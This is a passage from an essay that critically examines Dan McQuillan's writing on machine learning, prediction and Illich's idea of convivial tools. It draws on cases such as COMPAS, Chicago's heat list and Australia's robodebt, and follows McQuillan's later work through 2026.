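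Illich's remedy is more useful than his history. He proposes "negative design criteria", which rule out tools that threaten survival, justice or people's freedom to define their own work, rather than an engineering manual for convivial tools. His clearest example is speed. He argues that once any vehicle in a commuter system goes much faster than a bicycle, people as a whole spend more time on travel, counting traffic jams, waiting for connections and the hours they work to pay for it all. A community might therefore cap speeds at, say, 20 miles an hour. This kind of rule is attractive whether or not he is right about traffic, because anyone can check it without understanding engines.

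An equivalent for prediction might be that police may forecast burglaries by area but may not keep a score on any named person. McQuillan takes over the idea of limits without proposing one. Illich wanted communities to set them through politics, in temporary agreements that they keep revising, and not to leave the job to experts. (McQuillan later proposed people's councils, assemblies of those affected, for similar decisions.)

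Illich also separates distributive justice, which concerns who gets what, from participatory justice, which concerns who has a say in how things are made and used. He observes that prisoners in rich countries often have more goods and services than their families, but no control over what they receive. The dispute over COMPAS was almost entirely about distributive justice, since both sides were asking how the errors fell on black and white defendants. Even if the errors had fallen equally, the defendants would have had no say in whether a court should score them.

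McQuillan infers that people must build justice into new tools and not simply defend existing legal structures. This reading of Illich is fair but incomplete. Illich names the loss of respect for formal procedure as one of three obstacles to controlling tools, and one part of his book is called "The Recovery of Legal Procedure". His remedy therefore also includes due process, which McQuillan thinks algorithms are erasing.

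Illich proposes finding the limits through "counterfoil research". Its first task is to detect early signs that a tool is becoming destructive, and its second is to devise tools that leave people freer. Researchers also help people harmed by a tool to recognise themselves as a group. This is important for predictive systems, because people with high scores may have nothing else in common and may not know that they have been scored. ProPublica's reporters arguably did the first task for COMPAS when they worked out who bore the false positives. McQuillan sees the beginnings of counterfoil research in work like this, and mentions computer scientists in Utah who had found a way to detect bias in algorithms. He complains that such work lacks a vision of a better relationship with tools. The second task would supply one, but he says little about it himself.

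### What McQuillan claims for machine learning

Illich distinguished education, which institutions deliver like a product, from learning, which people do for themselves. McQuillan writes that machine learning "can become a convivial technology" to the extent that it supports learning in this sense and gives people confidence that they can solve their own problems. He also speculates that algorithms might help produce solidarity.

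McQuillan names no working system. He writes that it "is yet to be determined" whether justice through new tools would involve machine learning or perhaps the blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. A reader can't tell whether a convivial algorithm would be a new kind of algorithm, an existing one under new ownership, or a good way of teaching statistics.

Illich held that some tools are destructive no matter who owns them, even a workers' commune. The commentary *Tools for Conviviality Argument Insight Influence* (2022) likewise stresses that users' good intentions can't make every tool convivial. So if McQuillan wants to "invert" machine learning, he needs to say how its structure would change, not just who would own it.

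### Three tests on two systems

For Illich, a tool is convivial to the extent that anybody can easily use it, as often or as seldom as they like, for a purpose they choose. One can apply these tests to the Chicago heat list and to an invented example from the other end of the scale.

Suppose a tenants' association has 600 messages about repairs and wants to show the landlord which buildings are damp. Members label some of the messages by hand and fit a small model that gives each word a weight. "Mould" and "damp" count 2, "wall" counts 1 and "noise" counts −2, and any message that scores 2 or more goes on the damp list. "Mould on the bedroom wall" scores 3. "Black spots round the window" scores 0, so the model misses it. Any member can see why, label a few more messages like it, and fit the model again.

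| Illich's test | Chicago heat list | Tenants' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone use it? | No, only the police | Any member, though somebody has to maintain it |
| As often or as seldom as they like? | No, the 420 people on it can't opt out | Yes, members can go back to reading the messages |
| For purposes they choose? | No, the police choose the purpose | Yes, and they can change it |

Failing Illich's tests isn't enough to condemn the heat list. Illich warns against applying his criteria mechanically, and he would keep trains and some schools as long as they don't crowd out the alternatives. A criminal court would also fail the tests, since defendants don't choose to be there. The objection to the heat list also depends on the fact that it exposed people to police attention they could neither refuse nor answer.

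A system that passes Illich's three tests can still do harm. Suppose a neighbourhood group trains a similar model on notes from doorbell cameras to flag "suspicious" visitors. Any member of the group can use it whenever they like, for a purpose the group chose, but the visitors have no say. The three tests are about a tool's users, and the people harmed by predictions usually aren't the users. Another of Illich's principles does cover them, namely that one person's freedom to use tools may be limited for the sake of another person's equal freedom. McQuillan quotes this principle but never applies it, although it is more important for machine learning than the three tests.

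A simpler problem with the tenants' classifier is that somebody could read 600 messages in an afternoon. Machine learning is most useful with large amounts of data, and large institutions hold most of the data. A model small enough for a group to control may not be worth building. McQuillan's hope is most plausible for groups that already have more records than they can read.

### Two later readings of Illich

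Beinsteiner's *Conviviality, the Internet, and AI* (2020) draws a much less hopeful conclusion from the same book. In Beinsteiner's reading, Illich's main concern is whether users can understand how their tools work, because experts gain power over everybody else when only they can build or repair things. Illich did complain that pliers and screwdrivers were no longer enough to mend a modern car.

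Beinsteiner argues that ordinary software can escape this problem. If the code is open, as with the operating system GNU/Linux, people who can't program may still take part in deciding what it should do. But publishing a learned algorithm doesn't make it intelligible. As long as that remains so, a convivial society should not use machine learning for any socially relevant decision.

This is a definite limit, which McQuillan's paper lacks, but it is oddly placed. Many risk scores could be made readable without losing accuracy, and Beinsteiner's argument would give no reason to ban those, even though a readable heat list would still fail all three of Illich's tests. If helping patients find a clinic counts as socially relevant, the ban would also cover an opaque system that did this, even if patients could ignore its advice.

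Illich's favourite example, the telephone network, also fits badly with Beinsteiner's reading. Illich called it convivial, though few callers could have explained how an exchange worked. Quinton and Stefani (2026), in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, find this puzzling because the telephone system of the 1970s was closed, centrally run and impossible for its users to reprogram. They reason that the internet ought to be more convivial, since it lets people invent new services and runs largely on open-source software. They leave open whether Illich was wrong or whether a closed system can be convivial if it offers one simple service.

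Illich's explanation of why the telephone is convivial seems to deserve more weight than the paper gives it. Anyone with a coin could ring the person of their choice, and no bureaucrat could define what the two of them said. The phone company carried the conversation without supplying its content, whereas a risk score supplies the judgement itself. On this account, who decides matters more than who understands the machinery. Illich similarly warns against confusing data for a possible decision with the decision itself.

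Quinton and Stefani, who are computer scientists, also turn Illich's book into a checklist of five threats:

- biological degradation, or damage to the environment;
- radical monopoly, when one kind of tool crowds out every other way of meeting a need;
- polarisation, or growing imbalances of power;
- over-programming, when tools train people into narrow routines;
- obsolescence, when things and skills go out of date too fast.

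They find all five in digital technology at large, but the threats apply less evenly to a police risk score. A simple regression uses very little electricity, so the first threat hardly applies. Polarisation clearly does, because the police learn about residents, who learn nothing in return. Radical monopoly would set in if judges could no longer release anyone without a score, and over-programming if they lost the habit of weighing a case themselves. Obsolescence is less obvious but may be serious. Illich points out that law depends on judging new cases by old ones, which stops working when circumstances change too quickly. If a vendor refits its model every year, a successful challenge to this year's version may not help next year's defendants.

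The most practical part of Quinton and Stefani's article concerns workflow software, which assigns and tracks office tasks. They argue that such systems currently treat workers as "co-processors" that fill the gaps between automated steps. They propose software that stores know-how for people to learn from and lets them undo or interrupt its actions and question its reasons. They think workers should also be able to disconnect it entirely without anybody suffering for it. Quinton and Stefani also mention "self-obviating" systems, which people use at first, typically to learn something, and then discard. This is closer to McQuillan's idea of learning than anything in his own paper. But Quinton and Stefani are setting out a research agenda and have not built such a system, and they regard human autonomy alongside machine learning as an open question.

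These proposals suit an office better than a police force. A clerk can reverse a wrongly rejected form, but the police commander in Chicago could not undo a visit the neighbours had already seen. People would need the chance to object to a risk score before anyone acted on it. Keeping the option to switch the system off is also hard, because a court that has relied on scores for years can do without them only if its judges have stayed in practice at deciding on their own.

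## McQuillan's later work and the paper's reception, 2017 to 2026

In the years after the paper, McQuillan looked for better answers to two questions it had raised: why institutions trust predictions so readily, and who could stop a bad one. His next two articles on machine learning, from 2017 and 2018, do not describe the convivial algorithm that the paper had left undefined. Neither cites Illich, who became central to McQuillan's work again only in 2025.

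### Why people trust the numbers

The 2016 paper asserted that the commitment to prediction "runs too deep" for rules to restrain it. In 2017 McQuillan tried to explain why, using the history of science. Platonists believed that a perfect mathematical order lies behind the imperfect world we experience and is more real than that world. McQuillan thinks data science encourages a similar faith in a function that lies behind messy data. Officials then come to trust the function over anything the people the data describe could tell them.

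McQuillan's main example is Copernicus, who first proposed a simple arrangement of seven circles. It predicted the planets' positions less accurately than Ptolemy's system, and Copernicus had to add more circles to match Ptolemy's accuracy. He preferred his system for its symmetry, before its results gave any reason to prefer it. McQuillan infers that institutions can likewise stay committed to data science when its results disappoint them.

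The theory seems wrong about engineers, who test functions on new cases and drop the ones that predict badly, however elegant. It fits their customers better, such as the Chicago police officials who answered a charge of discrimination by pointing to the mathematics. But an agency can want a risk score simply because it is short of staff and money, without holding any metaphysical belief.

The 2017 article is stronger on what happens to the people who use the scores, whom the paper had mostly ignored. McQuillan borrows "thoughtlessness" from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who used the word for the way functionaries can take part in a terrible programme without judging it. His own, much milder example is a social worker who receives a score for the likelihood that parents will abuse a child and has no time to reflect on it. He also uses Miranda Fricker's idea of epistemic injustice, which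 includes giving someone's word too little credit because of prejudice. If the social worker believes the score over the parents without hearing them out, the parents are wronged even if the score turns out to be right.

McQuillan also gets closer to saying what a data scientist should do differently. He turns from Haraway to Sandra Harding, another feminist philosopher of science, who argues that research should start from the lives of people whom institutions serve badly. One of his examples is a reproductive biologist who tried to apply Harding's ideas. She conceded that there is no feminist way to pipette or to run a statistical test. But she did choose a different problem, moving from high doses of melatonin as a contraceptive to the hormone's other effects on the brain and on cells. By analogy, a data scientist would fit the model in the usual way but might choose a different outcome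 to predict. For instance, they could predict which hearings people will be unable to attend, instead of which defendants will miss a hearing.

This time McQuillan names a working system. Graph Commons, a project from Turkey, lets people without mathematical training draw maps of who is connected to whom. Its users had mapped the political and commercial ties behind the destruction of Gezi Park in Istanbul. It would do well on Illich's three tests, but it isn't machine learning, because the software only draws the connections people enter and makes no predictions about anybody. McQuillan offers it as a parallel and hopes for "machine learning for the people", so the 2016 paper's proposal still lacked a working machine learning example.

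### People's councils

In 2018 McQuillan proposed an institution for the convivial alternative and changed his metaphor for the danger of machine learning from paranoia to the "drone perspective". In a signature strike, a military drone attacks someone whose pattern of behaviour matches a profile, sometimes without the operators knowing who the person is. McQuillan argues that machine learning is similarly used to view people from above, at a distance, and pick out targets by pattern. The new metaphor keeps the 2016 paper's argument about preemption but drops the psychology, which was the weaker part.

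He also improved his account of COMPAS. The paper had called the score discriminatory, but McQuillan now gave Northpointe's side as well and accepted that no score could satisfy both measures of fairness when the groups' re-arrest rates differ. He concluded that people have to decide by discussion which measure matters more, because calculation can't settle it. This is a much better argument for a democratic remedy than any in the paper.

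McQuillan's remedy is the people's council, an assembly modelled on those of ancient Athens, where everyone affected has an equal say. People would meet face to face wherever automated decisions affected them severely. Councils dealing with similar matters, such as borders, education or social care, would send delegates they could recall to regional councils.

McQuillan offers two precedents. Users of mental health services formed patients' councils so that their own accounts would count alongside the psychiatrists'. In 1976, shop stewards at the arms manufacturer Lucas Aerospace drew up a plan to make socially useful products instead of weapons, including heat pumps, solar cells, wind turbines and hybrid power packs for vehicles. The Lucas plan is a good example of the second task in Illich's counterfoil research, devising better tools, though McQuillan doesn't make the connection.

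Patients' councils won a hearing and Lucas's management rejected the plan, so neither precedent shows a council stopping anything. McQuillan later developed the proposal in *Resisting AI*, and Nathan Schneider, reviewing the book, calls the record of such assemblies meagre. McQuillan is also vague about the councils' powers. A council that can only "question and challenge" a decision is a complaints procedure. A veto would need legal authority, and he doesn't explain where that would come from.

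A more basic difficulty is that the people a prediction harms may be a small minority. The Chicago heat list named about 420 people in a city of 2.7 million. An assembly of frightened residents might vote for the list, and the people on it would be too few to outvote them. Due process protects a single person against everybody else, which an equal say can't do. Councils could decide whether a city should have a heat list, but the people on it would still need a right to see the evidence against them and answer it.

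One of McQuillan's cases from 2018 shows how much that right matters even without machine learning. Australia's welfare agency used a system called "robodebt" to claim back benefits it thought it had overpaid, and left claimants to prove it wrong. The system's central step was to spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first six months, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those on benefits, so the system would raise a debt. The injustice came from using a bad estimate as proof and shifting the burden to the claimant, not from opacity in McQuillan's sense, since anybody could follow the calculation.

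### The anti-fascist argument

In *Resisting AI* (2022), McQuillan argues that AI amplifies existing inequalities and makes authoritarian politics easier. He denies that AI is itself fascist or inevitably leads to fascism. Following historians of fascism, he associates fascism with an ideology of national rebirth that defines the nation by ethnic membership, a crisis that seems beyond the usual political remedies, and an elite that turns to fascists to keep its power. In his view, AI matters because it sorts people into "us and them", governments promote it as the answer to crises, and it props up those who already have power.

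As he did with Scott in the paper, McQuillan looks for a match between the technology and a list of conditions that preceded historical disasters. He hedged the earlier match, and here he writes of "resonances" between AI's operations and the conditions for fascism. It is hard to know what evidence would count against a resonance. A classifier that sorts tumours into malignant and benign also draws a boundary between cases, and nobody would call that a step towards ethnic nationalism. The sorting is dangerous when a government uses it to take things away from a group, and that depends much more on the government's aims than on the boundary.

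Anti-fascism seems to have become central to McQuillan's work between 2017 and 2019, after the 2016 paper, although that paper already discussed authoritarian states. When he used Arendt's study of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in 2017, he added that "we are not concerned here with fascism per se". By 2019 he had published a chapter called "Non-fascist AI", according to the publication list kept by Goldsmiths.

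Other parts of the book return to ideas from the paper or earlier work. McQuillan still argues that AI borrows authority from science, that its decisions feed back into society, and that feminist standpoint theory can undermine its claims. He also reuses the state of exception, an idea from his 2015 work. Cabello Fernández-Delgado (2024) quotes his description of AI's version as "the computational production of the virtual camp". But McQuillan no longer organised his thinking around the words in the paper's title. He mentions neither Illich nor the paper in the introduction, and no heading in the table of contents contains "paranoia", "preemption" or "conviviality".

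In a review of *Resisting AI*, Stürmer and Carrigan (2023) find that the book lacks the detailed technical analysis needed to support its claims about social effects, a weakness already present in the 2016 paper. Cabello Fernández-Delgado praises the book's first chapter for explaining the technology. Both judgements can be right, because explaining how a network learns doesn't establish that this way of learning has a particular politics. The 2016 paper likewise explained gradient descent well, but nothing in that method makes an agency that uses it paranoid.

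In the review, George presents another of the paper's themes as the book's central argument, quoting McQuillan's claim that AI is an "epistemic power grab" which hides politics and ideology under its opacity. That may well describe an official who uses a score to avoid an argument. But the score need not be opaque, because a simple published formula can hide a political choice just as well if nobody asks who chose the target and the cut-off.

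The book is less settled on whether anyone should still try to make good AI. In 2018 McQuillan had written that machine learning methods were "not somehow inherently bad or dangerous". In the introduction to *Resisting AI* he calls the book "ultimately optimistic" and says that transforming AI may be possible. Stürmer and Carrigan describe the book as a call to restructure the technology. Schneider reads it as abolitionist and quotes a passage in which McQuillan denies that existing systems "are simply tools that can be turned to good ends". Perhaps McQuillan wanted to refuse existing AI while leaving open the possibility of a different kind, but he increasingly emphasized the refusal. In *A Just Transition Means Resisting AI*, published in Scottish Left Review, he describes workers' and people's councils as a "brake" on harm, a much smaller role than designing better systems.

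### Illich again, and decomputing

McQuillan returned to Illich in *The role of the University is to resist AI* (2025), a seminar given at Goldsmiths that June, which takes *Tools for Conviviality* as its text. It argues that AI's effect on higher education comes mainly from history. In McQuillan's view, fifty years of neoliberal policy had already made education uniform, so nobody should be shocked that students hand their thinking over to a machine.

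He proposes counterfoil research as work for a university, and he brings in ideas from Illich that the paper had left out. One is radical monopoly, which at a university would mean that students could no longer complete a course without AI, for example because teachers set workloads assuming that everybody uses it. Another is natural scale, Illich's idea that a tool starts to defeat its own purpose once it grows beyond a certain size.

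McQuillan also adopts the Matrix of Convivial Technology, a checklist by the degrowth researcher Andrea Vetter. It covers how a technology affects relations between people, who can make and use it, how easily they can adapt it, how it affects living things, and whether the effort is in proportion to the result. The matrix addresses some possible objections to Illich's three tests. For example, a doorbell camera that flags "suspicious" visitors passes those tests because its users control it, but would do badly on relations between people.

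In 2016 McQuillan suggested that machine learning could become convivial if it supported people's own learning, but in the seminar he uses Illich to argue that a university should resist AI. The later position is closer to Illich in one way, since Illich believed that some tools are destructive whoever owns them. It fits oddly with Illich's criticism of schools, though, because McQuillan relies on a degree-granting institution to defend learning, and by his own account that institution has already become rather like a machine.

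McQuillan calls the wider programme "decomputing". In *Responsible AI means Decomputing*, a talk from 2025, he says it begins with less computing, especially fewer of the enormous data centres behind generative AI. He extends the idea to AI's dependence on scale and on extracting data, labour and natural resources. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), he derives it from degrowth, "deautomatisation" and a convivial approach to technology. He also rejects the liberal campaign for "digital sovereignty", which he thinks helps an emerging "technofascism". This rejection follows if the problem is the tool itself and not who owns it, a question the 2016 paper left unclear.

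Decomputing has moved far from the systems the paper discussed. A questionnaire-based score like COMPAS can run on an ordinary laptop. SKYNET needed more computing power, but the NSA was running it in 2012, long before the present boom in data centres. Closing the largest data centres would therefore barely affect risk scores and police forecasts. Only the deautomatising part of the programme, taking decisions back from machines, would address them.

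### Whether it matters that the tools work

In the seminar, McQuillan claims that AI tools don't work as advertised. He puts it more strongly in the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, where he calls AI "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims".

In 2018 McQuillan was troubled that AI systems such as Google's FaceNet worked and nobody could tell how. He reported that FaceNet had scored 99.63 per cent on a standard test of matching faces, where people score between 97.53 and 99.20 per cent, and called the result "somewhat uncanny". By 2022 his view had changed, and he was calling AI a fragile technology.

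By 2026 McQuillan had extended the claim that the tools fail to AI as a whole, and in that general form it is wrong. By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, and they often finished programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. McQuillan could answer that companies and governments promise much more than this, including cures for social problems, which would be a fair but limited reply. The claim is still plausible for the systems the 2016 paper discussed. Success in mathematics is little evidence about risk scores, because a computer can check a proof, while a model that predicts reoffending has only arrest records to learn from, whoever or whatever builds it.

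One of his arguments in the March talk depends heavily on the claim that AI can't deliver. He sees a contradiction in the enormous investment it continues to attract, and takes this as a sign of a deeper crisis, to which AI is a "fake solution". If AI can deliver a lot, the contradiction mostly disappears, since investors may just expect to make money. They may be expecting too much, but speculative bubbles are common even when the world order isn't collapsing.

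Most of what McQuillan takes from Illich still applies to AI systems that work well, and some of it applies more strongly. People can do without a bad tool, so it rarely achieves what Illich called a radical monopoly. Cars crowded out walking because they worked. An AI system that writes excellent essays threatens learning more than one that writes poor essays, because students have more reason to use it and teachers have more trouble noticing. Illich's idea of natural scale also still applies, provided one measures the right thing. Larger models may keep producing better essays, but universities set essays so that students will learn to think, and students could be learning less all the while. Finding out whether they are requires experiments, because demonstrations of what a model can write don't measure what students learn.

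The argument about who decides doesn't depend on how well the algorithms perform either. The people on a perfectly accurate heat list would still have had no say in whether it should exist. McQuillan weakens his case by tying it to a prediction that the machines will keep failing.

### Who took up the paper

McQuillan made little use of the paper in the next few years. He cited it in 2017 for the claim that a model's predictions can reinforce themselves by changing how people behave. In a 2018 article he made nearly the same point but cited only Adrian Mackenzie for it. He cited his own work from 2015 and 2017 on other points in that article, but not the 2016 paper.

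The paper's convivial alternative had modest uptake in the literature most likely to use it. Beinsteiner in 2020 and Quinton and Stefani in 2026 both applied Illich's *Tools for Conviviality* to digital technology without citing McQuillan's paper. Beinsteiner's position was directly opposed to the paper's, since he wanted to keep machine learning out of every socially relevant decision and McQuillan had hoped to make it convivial. By the time McQuillan returned to Illich in 2025, he had moved most of the way towards Beinsteiner's position.
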